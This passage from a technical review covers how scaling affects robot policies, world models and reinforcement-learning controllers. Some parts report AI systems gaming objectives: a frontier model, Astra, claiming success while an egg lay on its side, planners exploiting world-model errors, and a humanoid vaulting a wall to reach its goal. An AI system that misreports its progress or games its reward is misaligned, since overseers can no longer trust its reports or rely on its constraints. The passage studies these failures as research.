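The jump coincides with a change of model family, so DeepSeek's model differs from the others in architecture and pretraining data as well as size. In the RoboCasa timing tests, it also received 568 input tokens per observation, compared with 212 for every other backbone, so its input may have included more detail about the scene. The experiment included no smaller DeepSeek model and no backbone between 32 and 552 billion parameters, so it can't establish whether size is the reason this backbone is better.

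### Where a larger backbone did worse

Increasing the Qwen3-VL backbone from 2 to 32 billion parameters lowered its average success rate on LIBERO-PRO from 29.3% to 22.8%. The whole loss came from tests that changed the surroundings, where success fell from 24.2% to 11.6% on one set of tasks and from 25.2% to 12.6% on another. When the objects changed instead, success rose from 38.4% to 44.2%.

Each figure comes from 500 episodes, so chance in the test episodes is unlikely to explain a halving. This could be a weakness that grew with scale. A test without altered surroundings would have missed it, since the larger backbone scored higher on ordinary LIBERO. The result also fits Saxena and colleagues' finding that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did worse than a smaller version on visual jigsaws.

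But the pattern doesn't hold in the Cosmos-Reason2 family. With altered surroundings, scores at 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters rose and then fell in the first set of tasks (20.6%, 32.6% and 19.2%) but kept rising in the second (11.8%, 23.6% and 32.4%). Yu and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of these swings may come from the random seed. Researchers would need to retrain both policies several times and look at how the robot fails before calling the Qwen3-VL result a new failure mode.

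The largest backbone also performed unevenly. On a microwave task with randomised objects, it succeeded in 73.3% of episodes, while every smaller backbone tested succeeded in between 81% and 90%. When the team randomised more of the scene, the largest backbone had the highest success rate on the same task.

The gap between small and large backbones also depends on training time. With five demonstrations per task and 5,000 training steps, the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 scored 39.4% on a LIBERO test of following instructions, and the 552-billion-parameter backbone scored 77.4%. After 20,000 steps, the scores were 67.4% and 77.2%. Most of the gap closed because the policy with the small backbone needed longer to learn. On a test with longer tasks, the gap shrank from 38 points to 21. A developer who stopped training both policies at 5,000 steps would overestimate how much a larger backbone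 matters.

### Plugging in a charger

Yu and colleagues also tested three policies on a real two-armed robot. One arm picks up a phone charger and hands it to the other, which plugs it into a power strip. In ten trials with familiar positions, the policy with the 2-billion-parameter backbone succeeded four times and the one with the 552-billion-parameter backbone nine times. All the failures in these trials came during insertion, after the robot had grasped the charger and passed it across.

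The two had nearly identical validation action errors, 0.0095 and 0.0094. If the difference in success is real, validation action error, the usual measure of progress, did not reflect it.

A third policy used the backbone of π0.5, which is far smaller than DeepSeek's but had already been trained on a large amount of robot data. It succeeded in eight of ten trials. Pretraining on robot data may therefore provide most of the benefit of a giant backbone on this task, though ten trials are too few to distinguish eight successes from nine. With the charger or power strip in unfamiliar positions, the three policies succeeded in 5, 7 and 8 of 15 trials, in the same order.

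The policy with the 2-billion-parameter backbone triggered several safety stops because it left too little room between the arms. The policy with the largest backbone, at 552 billion parameters, triggered none, and the team doesn't report any new kind of failure with it.

The largest backbone added a modest delay. In the RoboCasa timing tests, it took a median of 216 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, compared with 115 for the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2. The action head accounted for about 70 milliseconds of each figure. The larger policy needed four graphics cards instead of one. With the charger, the delays were 384 and 311 milliseconds, but the policy with the largest backbone still finished its successful trials sooner because it spent less time lining up the plug. The charger and the power strip don't move on their own, so the test doesn't show how the policy would handle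 a moving target.

### A general-purpose model in direct control

Some teams have skipped the action head and used a frontier model to control the robot. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) tested Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, in six areas, mostly in simulation. In direct control, Astra takes in images and outputs numbers, such as a target position for the gripper, which conventional software uses to move the robot. In hybrid control, π0.5 proposes movements and Astra accepts or corrects them.

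On ten tasks that mostly involve picking up and placing objects with one arm, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials under direct control, while π0.5 succeeded in 18 of 50 without training on those tasks. On ten harder two-armed tasks, which include folding clothes and building a tower, Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 trials on its own and the hybrid succeeded in 24. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that a separate evaluation on the same two-armed benchmark also found Astra better at understanding tasks than at precise control.

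Astra did especially badly at turning an object within a robotic hand. It kept hold of a block in all five trials, but the block was close to its target angle only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for controllers trained on the task by reinforcement learning. To keep a block turning, some fingers must let go and move while the others support it. Astra failed mainly because it hardly changed its grip. Small models in RoboJEPA failed because they let go of objects, but a test that recorded only drops would have missed Astra's failure.

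Astra also misjudged whether it had finished. In one trial, it reported success while an egg lay on its side instead of upright. When a humanoid robot passed a carton between its hands, Astra sometimes treated closed fingers as a secure grip even though the table or the other hand still carried the weight. A policy that outputs only motor commands can't announce success too early, but losing track of progress isn't unique to frontier models, as π0.5's repeated requests for a spice bottle show.

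In another failure of hybrid control, the larger model, Astra, spoiled tasks that π0.5 could do alone. Across 75 trials in simulated kitchens, the hybrid succeeded 29 times and π0.5 alone 17 times. But π0.5 alone completed three of five trials of setting up a coffee mug and two of five of washing lettuce, while the hybrid completed none of either. On the simplest familiar tasks, each succeeded in 13 of 25 trials, though not in the same 13. The overall success rate would not show that adding Astra had lowered performance on some tasks.

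Walking was harder still. Astra had to plan a humanoid's whole-body movement, and for each request it had to produce 1,625 numbers describing a consistent half-second of motion. On its first attempt at an obstacle course, the robot fell. On the next three it stayed upright but made almost no progress, and on the fifth it walked for 30 seconds and stopped 6.5 metres short of the goal. A specialised planner reached the goal in 13 seconds.

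Those 30 seconds of walking took 250 requests, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulation was paused for more than two and a half hours in total while Astra worked. A real robot would have fallen over long before the first answer arrived. The 552-billion-parameter backbone needs only a fraction of a second when it runs once per action chunk without writing out any reasoning, so size alone probably doesn't explain the delay.

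*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra comes close to perfect scores on many separate benchmarks if it has a well-designed interface, examples to follow and enough time. It has more trouble transferring skills between tasks, completing long tasks, recovering from failures, and limiting time, cost and danger. Some of these problems, such as poor recovery, may look new at frontier scale only because smaller models seldom got far enough to show them. The Galbot team compared Astra with specialised robot policies, not with smaller general-purpose models given the same interface, so we can't tell from its results which failures came with size.

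## What breaks and what appears when learned dynamics models are scaled up?

A robot that plans with a world model can fail because the model's predictions are poor, or because the planner picks the actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. More training compute clearly improves the predictions, but it is much less clear whether it prevents the second kind of failure.

### Planning towards a picture

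RoboJEPA, the family of world models whose smaller members kept dropping objects, predicts image features rather than images. A separate network, V-JEPA 2.1, which Zholus and colleagues kept frozen, encodes each camera image as a grid of features, which are lists of numbers that describe patches of the image. The world model takes the current features and an action and predicts the next features. It can then predict a whole sequence by repeating this step with its own prediction and another action.

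The encoder also turns the picture of the finished task into features, and the planner scores each action sequence by how far its predicted features are from those of the goal. The planner then searches repeatedly around the best sequences, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. An error in the first predicted step carries into the second, much as a policy's mistake changes its next observation, but here this happens before the robot moves.

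### A scaling law that bends

Zholus and colleagues trained RoboJEPA on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. To measure "imagination error", they gave each model a starting moment from a scene absent from its training and the next nine recorded actions. They then averaged the absolute difference between the predicted and actual features. At each level of training compute, they kept the lowest error that any size of model had reached, and found that it follows this formula:

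L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

L is the error, C is the training compute in FLOPs, and E is a floor that more compute can't lower. A, α and γ are fitted constants. If γ is zero, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor, and the error above the floor plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. A positive γ bends that line downwards, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the error above the floor than the one before. Zholus and colleagues call this formula a second-order power law.

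For DROID, a dataset recorded on real robot arms, the fit gives E = 0.218, A = 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, ln C is 46.05 and the exponent is 0.847, so the error above the floor is 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ × (10²⁰)^0.847, or about 0.07. The table repeats the calculation at higher compute and adds the ordinary power law that the team fitted to the same models. The constants are rounded, so the errors are approximate, but the rounding hardly affects the shares.

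| Training compute (FLOPs) | Error above the floor | Share left after a tenfold increase | Total error | Total error, ordinary power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.070 | – | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| 10²¹ | 0.038 | 54% | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| 10²² | 0.016 | 42% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10²³ | 0.005 | 33% | 0.223 | 0.219 |

The total error falls by a smaller percentage each time (11%, then 9%, then 5%) because less of it remains above the floor, although progress looks like it is accelerating in the third column. The last row uses slightly more compute than the most heavily trained model, which used 9.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

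The team chose the second-order law by testing how well four formulas extrapolated. They fitted each formula to the models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and compared its predictions with results from the 4-billion and 8-billion models. The second-order law missed by an average of 0.0006 on DROID and 0.0014 on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, while the ordinary power law missed by 0.0020 and 0.0037. As the table shows, the two formulas give almost the same predictions up to 10²² FLOPs, so the team needed results from the largest models to choose between them.

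Those models therefore served both to choose the formula and to show how well it predicts. A stricter test would be to fix the formula, predict the error of a still larger model, and then train that model. The formula also can't hold at every scale, since below about 10¹⁸ FLOPs it predicts that error rises with compute. The estimated error floor depends on the formula too. For the simulated kitchens, it is 0.171 under the second-order law and 0.075 under the ordinary one, so a developer using the ordinary law would expect much more improvement from further scaling.

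One of the four formulas, the broken neural scaling law that Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2022, is particularly useful for finding a change in behaviour. It joins two power laws at a breakpoint, which might mark any scale at which the models began to learn differently. On DROID, the fit puts the break at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, close to the smallest training runs. For the simulated kitchens, it puts the break at 2.6 × 10³⁶ FLOPs, more than thirteen orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, which means that the measurements contain no clear break. Neither breakpoint falls where the robot gained a new ability.

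### Four abilities at four levels of compute

To find out what the falling error does for a robot, Zholus and colleagues set four tasks in the simulated kitchens:

| Task | Distance to the goal | Actions per trial | Steps planned ahead | Compute at which the ability appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position in open space | 25–35 cm | 5 | 1 | about 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| Move an object already in the gripper | 11–26 cm | 5 | 1 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
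| Reach a position behind an appliance | 25–50 cm | 18 | 5 | about 10²¹ |
| Push a bag of flour | 10–15 cm | 18 | 5 | about 10²² |

Something new appears at every factor of three to ten, which looks close to what the strict claim predicts, but the spacing depends heavily on which tasks the team chose. They designed the four tasks to test increasingly difficult skills, and a different set would have put the thresholds elsewhere. A smaller appliance or a shorter push might have added thresholds between the existing ones, and opening a drawer might have added one beyond the last.

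Besides difficulty, the tasks also differ in planning and training. The planner looked one step ahead in the first two and five steps ahead in the others, and the models for the last two had a different final stage of training. The reward is the share of the initial distance to the goal that the robot has covered, with a minimum of zero. An arm that ends up further from the goal than it started scores the same as one that never moved, so a flat stretch at the bottom of a curve could hide differences between small models.

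Pushing has the most striking threshold. No model succeeded below about 10²² FLOPs, even though a trial counts as a success if the bag moves towards its target at all. The planner may account for some of this sharpness. The arm is in the same position in the goal picture as at the start, so only the bag looks different. If the model can't predict that a push will move the bag, the plan that scores best is probably to stay still. As the predictions gradually improve, the expected benefit of pushing may at some point outweigh the errors in predicting the arm's path to the bag and back. A small improvement in the model would then switch the planner from never pushing to pushing.

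Zholus and colleagues conclude that this threshold depends on training compute, not parameter count. But only the models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained with more than 10²² FLOPs, so that conclusion is based on a fourfold range of sizes.

All four thresholds mark gains. The scores measure only progress towards the goal, so they wouldn't show whether a new ability came with a fault, such as knocking something over on the way.

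### When larger models planned worse

Zholus and colleagues first tried the obstacle task with the models that had produced the scaling law. The models' imagination error fell predictably, but smaller models often beat larger ones at the task. For example, the 300-million-parameter model earned a higher final reward than the 1-billion-parameter one. More training compute still helped a little on average, but a developer who used the law to choose a model for this task could easily have chosen a more expensive one that performed worse.

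The team blames a mismatch between training, when the models predicted from their own output for only two steps at a time, and planning, which required predictions five steps ahead. The first two tasks need only one step, so they wouldn't expose the problem.

Retraining every model from scratch would have taken too much compute, so the team repeated only the final stage, in which the learning rate falls to zero over 5,000 training steps. This time they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead. Larger models then did consistently better, and the reward began to rise at about 10²¹ FLOPs and levelled off around 10²².

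Training with ten-step predictions may not explain all of the improvement, because the new recipe also doubled the image resolution in each direction. Edges and gaps that are blurred at the lower resolution could matter a great deal when an arm reaches around an appliance. Training with ten-step predictions at the old resolution would separate the two causes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each training step in the new final stage took more than three times as much computation as before.

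The new recipe also lowered the fitted floor, so part of the formula's supposedly irreducible error came from how the team trained the models. A plateau near the old floor therefore wouldn't have shown that world models had reached their limit.

The remaining limit may be the data. Zholus and colleagues say that their fits are already close to data saturation, where a larger model gains little without new recordings. They attribute this to training for several passes over a fixed dataset, but an appendix describes the same runs as a single pass, in which case repetition can't be the reason. They expect further progress to depend on more varied robot data as well as more parameters.

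### An encoder that didn't scale

RoboJEPA came closest to a failure caused by size before its main experiments, when it used an earlier encoder, V-JEPA 2. Beyond a certain size, the world model often collapsed during training, and enlarging the dataset made training unstable or sometimes made the error diverge. The collapse was surprising because the encoder was frozen. In models of this type, collapse usually means that the encoder and predictor settle on features that are easy to predict because they contain no information, and a frozen encoder can't change its features.

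Switching to V-JEPA 2.1 solved the problem. Published tests suggest a reason:

| Test of the encoder | V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the action in a video (higher is better) | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Recognising physically impossible events (higher is better) | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Labelling each part of an image (higher is better) | 24.4% | 47.9% |
| Estimating depth (lower is better) | 0.642 | 0.307 |

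The two encoders are about equally good at summarising a whole scene, but the newer one is much better at describing each part of it. Zholus and colleagues suggest that this local detail matters more for scaling a robot's world model than how well the encoder captures physics. The comparison can't confirm this, because the newer encoder is also twice as large and was trained differently. The team doesn't say at what size the collapses began or show the failed runs, so we can't tell whether the collapses started abruptly.

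Stability also depended on query-key normalisation, the fix for oversized attention scores that Wortsman and colleagues tested in language models. Zholus and colleagues found this normalisation particularly important as models and datasets grew.

### What changed on the real arm

The scaling law carried over to the real robot only roughly. The success rate for grasping an object rose from 30% with the smallest model to 67% with the largest. For pick-and-place, where dropping the object along the way doesn't count as a failure, the rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the 2-billion-parameter model did best, at 31%.

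The team also gave partial credit, which ranked the models differently from the success rate in the lifting task. The 100-million-parameter model had the highest average progress of any model, 72%, but completed only 20% of its trials. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65% and completed half. The smaller model evidently got a long way into the task and then lost the object, which fits its weak control of the gripper. Average progress alone would not have shown that the larger model was better at holding on to the object.

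Small models usually moved smoothly and approached objects accurately, but they seldom recovered if the gripper arrived in a bad position. Larger models could adjust and try again. Zholus and colleagues describe the 300-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models as in between, so recovery seems to have improved gradually.

To see what the models were predicting, the team trained another network to turn predicted features into pictures. The contact between gripper and object is blurred in the pictures from small models and becomes clear only with larger ones, as does the folding of cloth. This may explain the dropped objects, because a planner won't reliably keep the gripper closed if the predictions don't distinguish a firm grip from a loose one. The picture network adds some detail that isn't in the features, but the team used the same network for every model size, so the differences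 should come from the world models.

### World models of a video game

Before RoboJEPA, Pearce and colleagues had already found power laws for world models, similar to those of language models. In addition to their imitation experiments on recordings of the game *Bleeding Edge*, they trained networks to predict the game's next image from earlier images and the player's actions.

The best way to divide extra compute between parameters and data depended on how the images were encoded. With 256 tokens per image, the fitted law implies that ten times the compute is best used for about three times the parameters and three times the data. With 540 tokens, it implies about four times the parameters and a little over twice the data. A second fitting method gives six times the parameters for the 540-token case, so the exact division is uncertain. The choice of encoder had a more drastic effect in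 RoboJEPA, where it determined whether larger models could be trained at all.

Pearce and colleagues report a correlation of around 0.8 between a world model's prediction error and the quality of the video it generates. They also suggest that as the error falls, the model might first learn shapes and colours, then textures and physics, then rare interactions between objects, and finally the behaviour of other players. They offer this order as an intuition rather than a result, but RoboJEPA's tasks follow a similar one, with free movement first and contact with loose objects last.

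One plausible reason is that the average error weights every patch of the image equally. The robot's arm is always in view, whereas contact with an object occupies a few patches for a few moments. A model can therefore lower its average error a great deal before it predicts contact well, and later improvements in predicting contact barely change the average. In the simulated kitchens, under the scaling law for the original training recipe, the error falls only from about 0.24 to 0.20 between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs. By the end of that range, models trained with the improved recipe had begun to predict the bag being pushed.

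### Familiar scenes, unfamiliar physics

A smooth scaling law describes only the situations in which researchers measured it. The test data that Zholus and colleagues call out-of-distribution shows scenes the models had never seen, but the robots, the kinds of task and the way people operated the arm all appear in the training data. The test shows whether a model can predict a familiar movement in a new scene. It gives little evidence of how well the model would predict the motion of an object far heavier or faster than any in the recordings.

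Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this sort of generalisation in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained video models on simulated objects that follow simple laws of mechanics, so they could check each generated video against the correct motion. The models were nearly perfect in situations like those in training, and larger scale measurably improved their results when tests combined familiar elements in new ways. They failed outside the range of the training data, and making them larger didn't solve the problem. They seemed to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule.

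*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, draws a similar conclusion about current video generators. Objects in their videos usually fall down and liquids usually flow, but nothing in the models makes the videos follow physical laws. The survey leaves open whether training on more video can fix this or a model also needs to act on the world and observe the results.

This fault persists as models grow, but it could look new in a larger model, because nobody will test a model on an unusually slippery floor until it can predict what an ordinary push will do.

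RoboJEPA, unlike these video models, receives the robot's actions as input and learns from several robots. That may help it learn cause and effect, but its published tests don't include objects or forces outside the training range.

### How a planner exploits a model's mistakes

A planner is more likely than a person to run into a model's worst errors because it searches for plans that the model scores well, and a plan can score well either because it is good or because the model underestimates how badly it will go. Suppose that 1,000 action sequences are equally useless, and that the model's errors in scoring them are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the sequence with the best score will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With a million sequences, it will look about 4.9 standard deviations better. RoboJEPA's planner scores about 61,000 sequences for its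 first plan on the real arm.

The cross-entropy method can make this worse because it samples each new round of candidates around the highest-scoring ones from the previous round. If those scored well because of an error in the model, the next round will explore the same error more thoroughly.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. They compare it with adversarial images, such as coloured blocks adjusted by a computer until an image classifier is almost certain they show a cat. In one test, a simulated agent must pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal. Its world model, DINO-WM, has about 20 million parameters by Zholus and colleagues' estimate, roughly the size of the smallest RoboJEPA. The planner tried 300 action sequences in each round, and after every round the researchers executed its current plan to see whether it really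 worked.

| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout the 30 rounds, but the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved in an earlier round. Tian and colleagues call this share the adversarial rate.

In seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the rate was at most 8%. On the wall task with the same kind of planner, the rate was 52% for DINO-WM and 14% for JEPA-WM, so some models are much easier for a planner to exploit than others.

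On the wall task, the model's predicted distance to the goal distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance. Limiting each of the planner's actions to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on that task from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. In the cube task, the planner had combined individually normal actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

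Planners that use gradients to adjust each action towards a better predicted result have a similar problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how such planners move towards action sequences unlike any in the training data. The model's errors on these sequences are large and accumulate over the imagined steps. The paper's remedy, which resembles DAgger, is to correct the trajectories the planner produces and train the world model further on the corrected trajectories.

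Tian and colleagues leave the world model unchanged and add a check to the planner. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the actions that would lead from the first to the second. If the estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the planner gives the plan a worse score. On the wall task, the check raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time in the cases they timed.

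Replanning also helps, because the robot carries out only part of a bad plan before the planner starts again. On the cube task, it raised success from 64% to 70% without the check and from 79% to 81% with it. But replanning makes the problem harder to notice, since a robot that recovers from a bad plan still counts as successful, and replanning can't repair an object that the first plan broke.

This is one of the clearer cases of a failure that grows with computation, though the added computation is used for search rather than training. A laboratory could make its robot perform worse by running the planner for more rounds, even with the same world model.

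### Does a larger model leave less to exploit?

If a larger model's errors are smaller everywhere, the planner has less to exploit. In the example with 1,000 useless sequences, halving the standard deviation of the errors halves the false advantage of the best-looking sequence. A scaling law doesn't guarantee this improvement, because it describes the average error on recorded actions, while the planner searches for the largest favourable error among actions that may never have been recorded.

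Two results from Tian and colleagues show how little average error can reveal. Much of the trouble on the wall task came from a mistake in the training data, where the agent moved twice as far per action in the images as in the stored positions. The model learned both versions, and its validation error looked normal. Further training on corrected positions reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%, while the same amount of further training on the faulty positions hardly helped. A larger model trained on the faulty data might well have learned the same contradiction.

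The second result comes from a task in which an agent moves between two rooms. The researchers recalculated some stored statistics that the network uses to normalise its inputs, which cut the validation error from 0.066 to 0.012. This fivefold improvement in prediction didn't make the planner much safer. The adversarial rate went from 7% to 10%, a difference of only a few problems, which could be chance.

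Tian and colleagues don't compare models of different sizes, but RoboJEPA does, using the same search settings for every size on the real arm. Its larger models succeeded more often, so exploitation didn't cancel out the benefit of better predictions, at least with a search of ten to fifteen rounds over the gripper's position and opening. But the success rates don't show whether failures came from plans that the model wrongly rated as good or from searches that found nothing better. Exploitation could also have contributed to the early results on the obstacle task, since the planner was searching over five-step predictions from models trained on only two-step predictions.

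The two studies could be combined fairly easily, because Zholus and colleagues say they are releasing all their trained models, and Tian and colleagues' test needs only a simulator and a planner that stops after each round. Running the test on all eight model sizes in the simulated kitchens would show how the adversarial rate changes between 22 million and 8 billion parameters. Repeating it with more rounds of search would show whether a larger model only delays the point at which further planning starts to do harm.

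## Do larger networks trained by reinforcement learning fail in new ways?

A planner that exploits a world model's mistakes has to find them again each time it plans, whereas reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring actions during training and stores the result in the network's parameters. Larger networks usually do better, but for a long time they often made controllers trained this way perform worse in simulation, and training sometimes collapsed. Researchers have since fixed much of that problem. They have made less progress on preventing more capable controllers from earning a higher reward while doing a worse job.

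### A target that moves

Networks for this kind of control have usually had only two to five layers. Many of the algorithms train two networks together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the robot's actions. The critic estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow it, with later rewards counting for less. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic learns by moving its estimate towards this target:

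target = r + γ × Q(next state, next action)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, Q is the critic's estimate, and γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. The second term comes from the critic, usually from a slowly updated copy. The target therefore shifts as the critic changes, unlike the recorded action in imitation learning, which stays the same throughout training.

The critic's value estimates become too high because the actor is trained towards actions whose value the critic happens to overestimate, and those inflated values are used to compute the next round of targets. If this adds an error of b at every step, the accumulated error B satisfies B = γ(B + b), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, B settles at 99b.

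After 10% of training, a controller has collected only 10% of its eventual experience, but it must already behave well enough to collect useful data. A large network might fit these clumsy early attempts too closely. A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn anything new, after a long time learning from shifting targets. This resembles the ossification that Generalist AI reported.

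*D2RL* (2020) reports that a simulated four-legged robot learned much more slowly when its networks had four layers instead of two, and that with eight layers training also became less stable. *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that adding layers made performance worse, while adding units to each layer improved it.

### Was it overfitting?

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, tested the most natural explanation for why large networks fail, which is that they overfit because a robot collects so little data. They started from a strong algorithm that learned 15 simulated tasks from images. They replaced the two hidden layers in its actor and the two in its critic with transformer blocks, using four for the critic and two for the actor.

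The blocks already had residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network on a steady scale. These two features had allowed image and language networks to grow. Even so, over ten random seeds per task, the larger networks did better than the smaller ones on only a few tasks and worse on many others, sometimes catastrophically.

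On a task that involves swinging a pole upright, the larger critic's error on its stored experience rose sharply, whereas overfitting should have kept it low. The gradients, which set how far each parameter moves in a training step, also grew and spiked. Bjorck and colleagues attribute this to the actor's gradient, which has to pass through every layer of the critic. If each layer can double a change in its input, four layers can multiply it by 16 and eight layers by 256.

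Their remedy, spectral normalisation, divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, so that the layer can no longer amplify it. The team applied it to every layer except the first and last. The same large networks then learned stably and beat the unnormalised versions on all tasks but one. This is good evidence that instability was limiting the networks' performance, although the direct check for overfitting covered only one task, with five runs.

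### Critics with millions of parameters

In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) later trained more than 15,000 agents to find out which changes let a critic grow. Their algorithm, BRO, uses residual connections, normalisation after each layer and weight decay, which keeps parameters small. It also periodically resets the parameters so that the networks can learn afresh. Performance rose as critics grew from 0.55 million to about 5 million parameters, then levelled off up to 26 million, the largest size tested. BRO exceeded 80% of the maximum score on 33 of 40 simulated tasks, compared with 18 for the best earlier algorithm of its type.

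The team also put three critic designs into BRO and compared them on tasks with a simulated dog:

| Critic design | Final return | Average value estimate | Error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's own | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| With spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

The plain critic greatly overestimated value. Its estimates were about 2,000 times as high as those of BRO's own critic, but the dog earned less than a quarter as much reward as it did with BRO's. The dog performed worst with the critic that used spectral normalisation, the remedy from 2021, even though that critic's estimates were only moderately high. Nauman and colleagues conclude that no single cause explains the failures.

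Enlarging the actor did not help and sometimes did harm. This is convenient for a physical robot because only the actor has to run after training. A larger critic requires more compute during training but doesn't delay the robot's movements afterwards.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison of sizes. On three simulated humanoid tasks, it widened plain networks and networks with the SimBa design from 0.1 to 17 million parameters, a little over two tenfold increases. Performance got worse as the plain networks grew, but kept improving with the SimBa design, which combines residual connections and layer normalisation with a step that puts all the robot's sensor readings on a common scale. On a set of hard humanoid and dog tasks, residual connections alone added about 50 points to the average return, layer normalisation alone about 150, and the full combination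 550.

Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to a bias towards simple functions. They measured how smoothly the output of untrained networks varied with the input, and the designs with smoother outputs later scaled better. But they compared so few designs that something else normalisation improves, such as training stability, could explain the ranking.

The old failure therefore came mainly from the training recipe, though size made it worse. Enlarging a plain network tenfold in 2020 would have made it fail, while the same increase with SimBa would have improved performance. Large transformers behave similarly when their training breaks down at a fixed learning rate.

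These repairs don't automatically work for every controller. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes training a VLA further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on simulated manipulation tasks. With PPO alone, performance collapsed on roughly half of the tasks. When the network also kept imitating stored successful examples, training became stable and the average success rate reached 93%, compared with 70% for the VLA after imitation alone.

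### A thousand layers

BRO and SimBa show that larger networks can perform better, but not that their behaviour changes qualitatively. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports such changes. Its networks had 4 to 64 layers on ten simulated tasks, and up to 1,024 on the hardest humanoid tasks.

Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, gives the robot a goal, such as a position to reach, and the robot has to explore without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward. Given a state and an action, the critic learns to distinguish a state the robot later reached from a batch of states from other attempts. The correct answers come from recorded experience, so the critic's training targets no longer depend on its own estimates. The networks also have residual connections and layer normalisation.

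The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal:

| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid going to a goal | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at what Wang and colleagues call a critical depth. This depth ranged from 8 layers for the four-legged robot in the large maze to 64 layers for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze.

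The humanoid also moved differently with deeper networks. With 4 layers, it fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, where a wall blocks the direct route, the humanoid with a 64-layer network struggled to get around the wall and collapsed. With 256 layers, it learned to fold forward and lever itself over the wall, or to sit on top and wriggle across.

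The 64-layer humanoid's collapse in the maze doesn't show a relapse, because the upright walk at 16 layers was in a different task. In the maze, the 64-layer network scored about 50 times as high as the 4-layer one. The vault over the wall is more relevant to the search for new failures. The training objective rewards only getting near the goal. If the wall were there to keep the robot away from people, vaulting over it would be a serious failure that the shallower networks weren't capable of.

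It is harder to say how sharp the thresholds are. Each network was twice as deep as the one before, so each jump could be a steep but gradual rise between the two depths. The scoring also hides partial progress, because a robot that stops just short of the goal area scores zero.

Exploration may also make the rise steeper. In one experiment, a "collector" network gathered all the experience, and a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. In ordinary training the network collects its own data, so a slightly better network finds better data and then improves further. Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL* had argued that exploration, environments and generalisation were the central problems of reinforcement learning, and that scale wouldn't get around them.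 In these experiments, though, a deeper network both explored better and learned more from good data.

The number of parameters doesn't determine where the jumps occur. On the basic humanoid task, a network with 4 very wide layers and about 35 million parameters did worse than a much smaller one with 8 narrow layers. The algorithm matters even more. In these tests, SAC, the standard actor-critic algorithm that SimBa improved, did no better or got worse with more than 4 layers. Yet on both humanoid mazes, SAC with a network of ordinary size did at least as well as the 64-layer contrastive network. So even if there is a real threshold at 64 layers, it would be specific to one way of training.

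Greater depth caused problems in two situations. When the contrastive method learned only from a fixed dataset, performance fell drastically in two of three environments as depth increased from 4 to 64 layers. At 1,024 layers, the actor's training error exploded as soon as training began. Wang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the actor at 512 layers and using 1,024 only for the critic. This failure appeared at a new size, but it resembles the instabilities that normalisation had fixed in smaller networks, so a better training setup might prevent it.

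### The car that refused to merge

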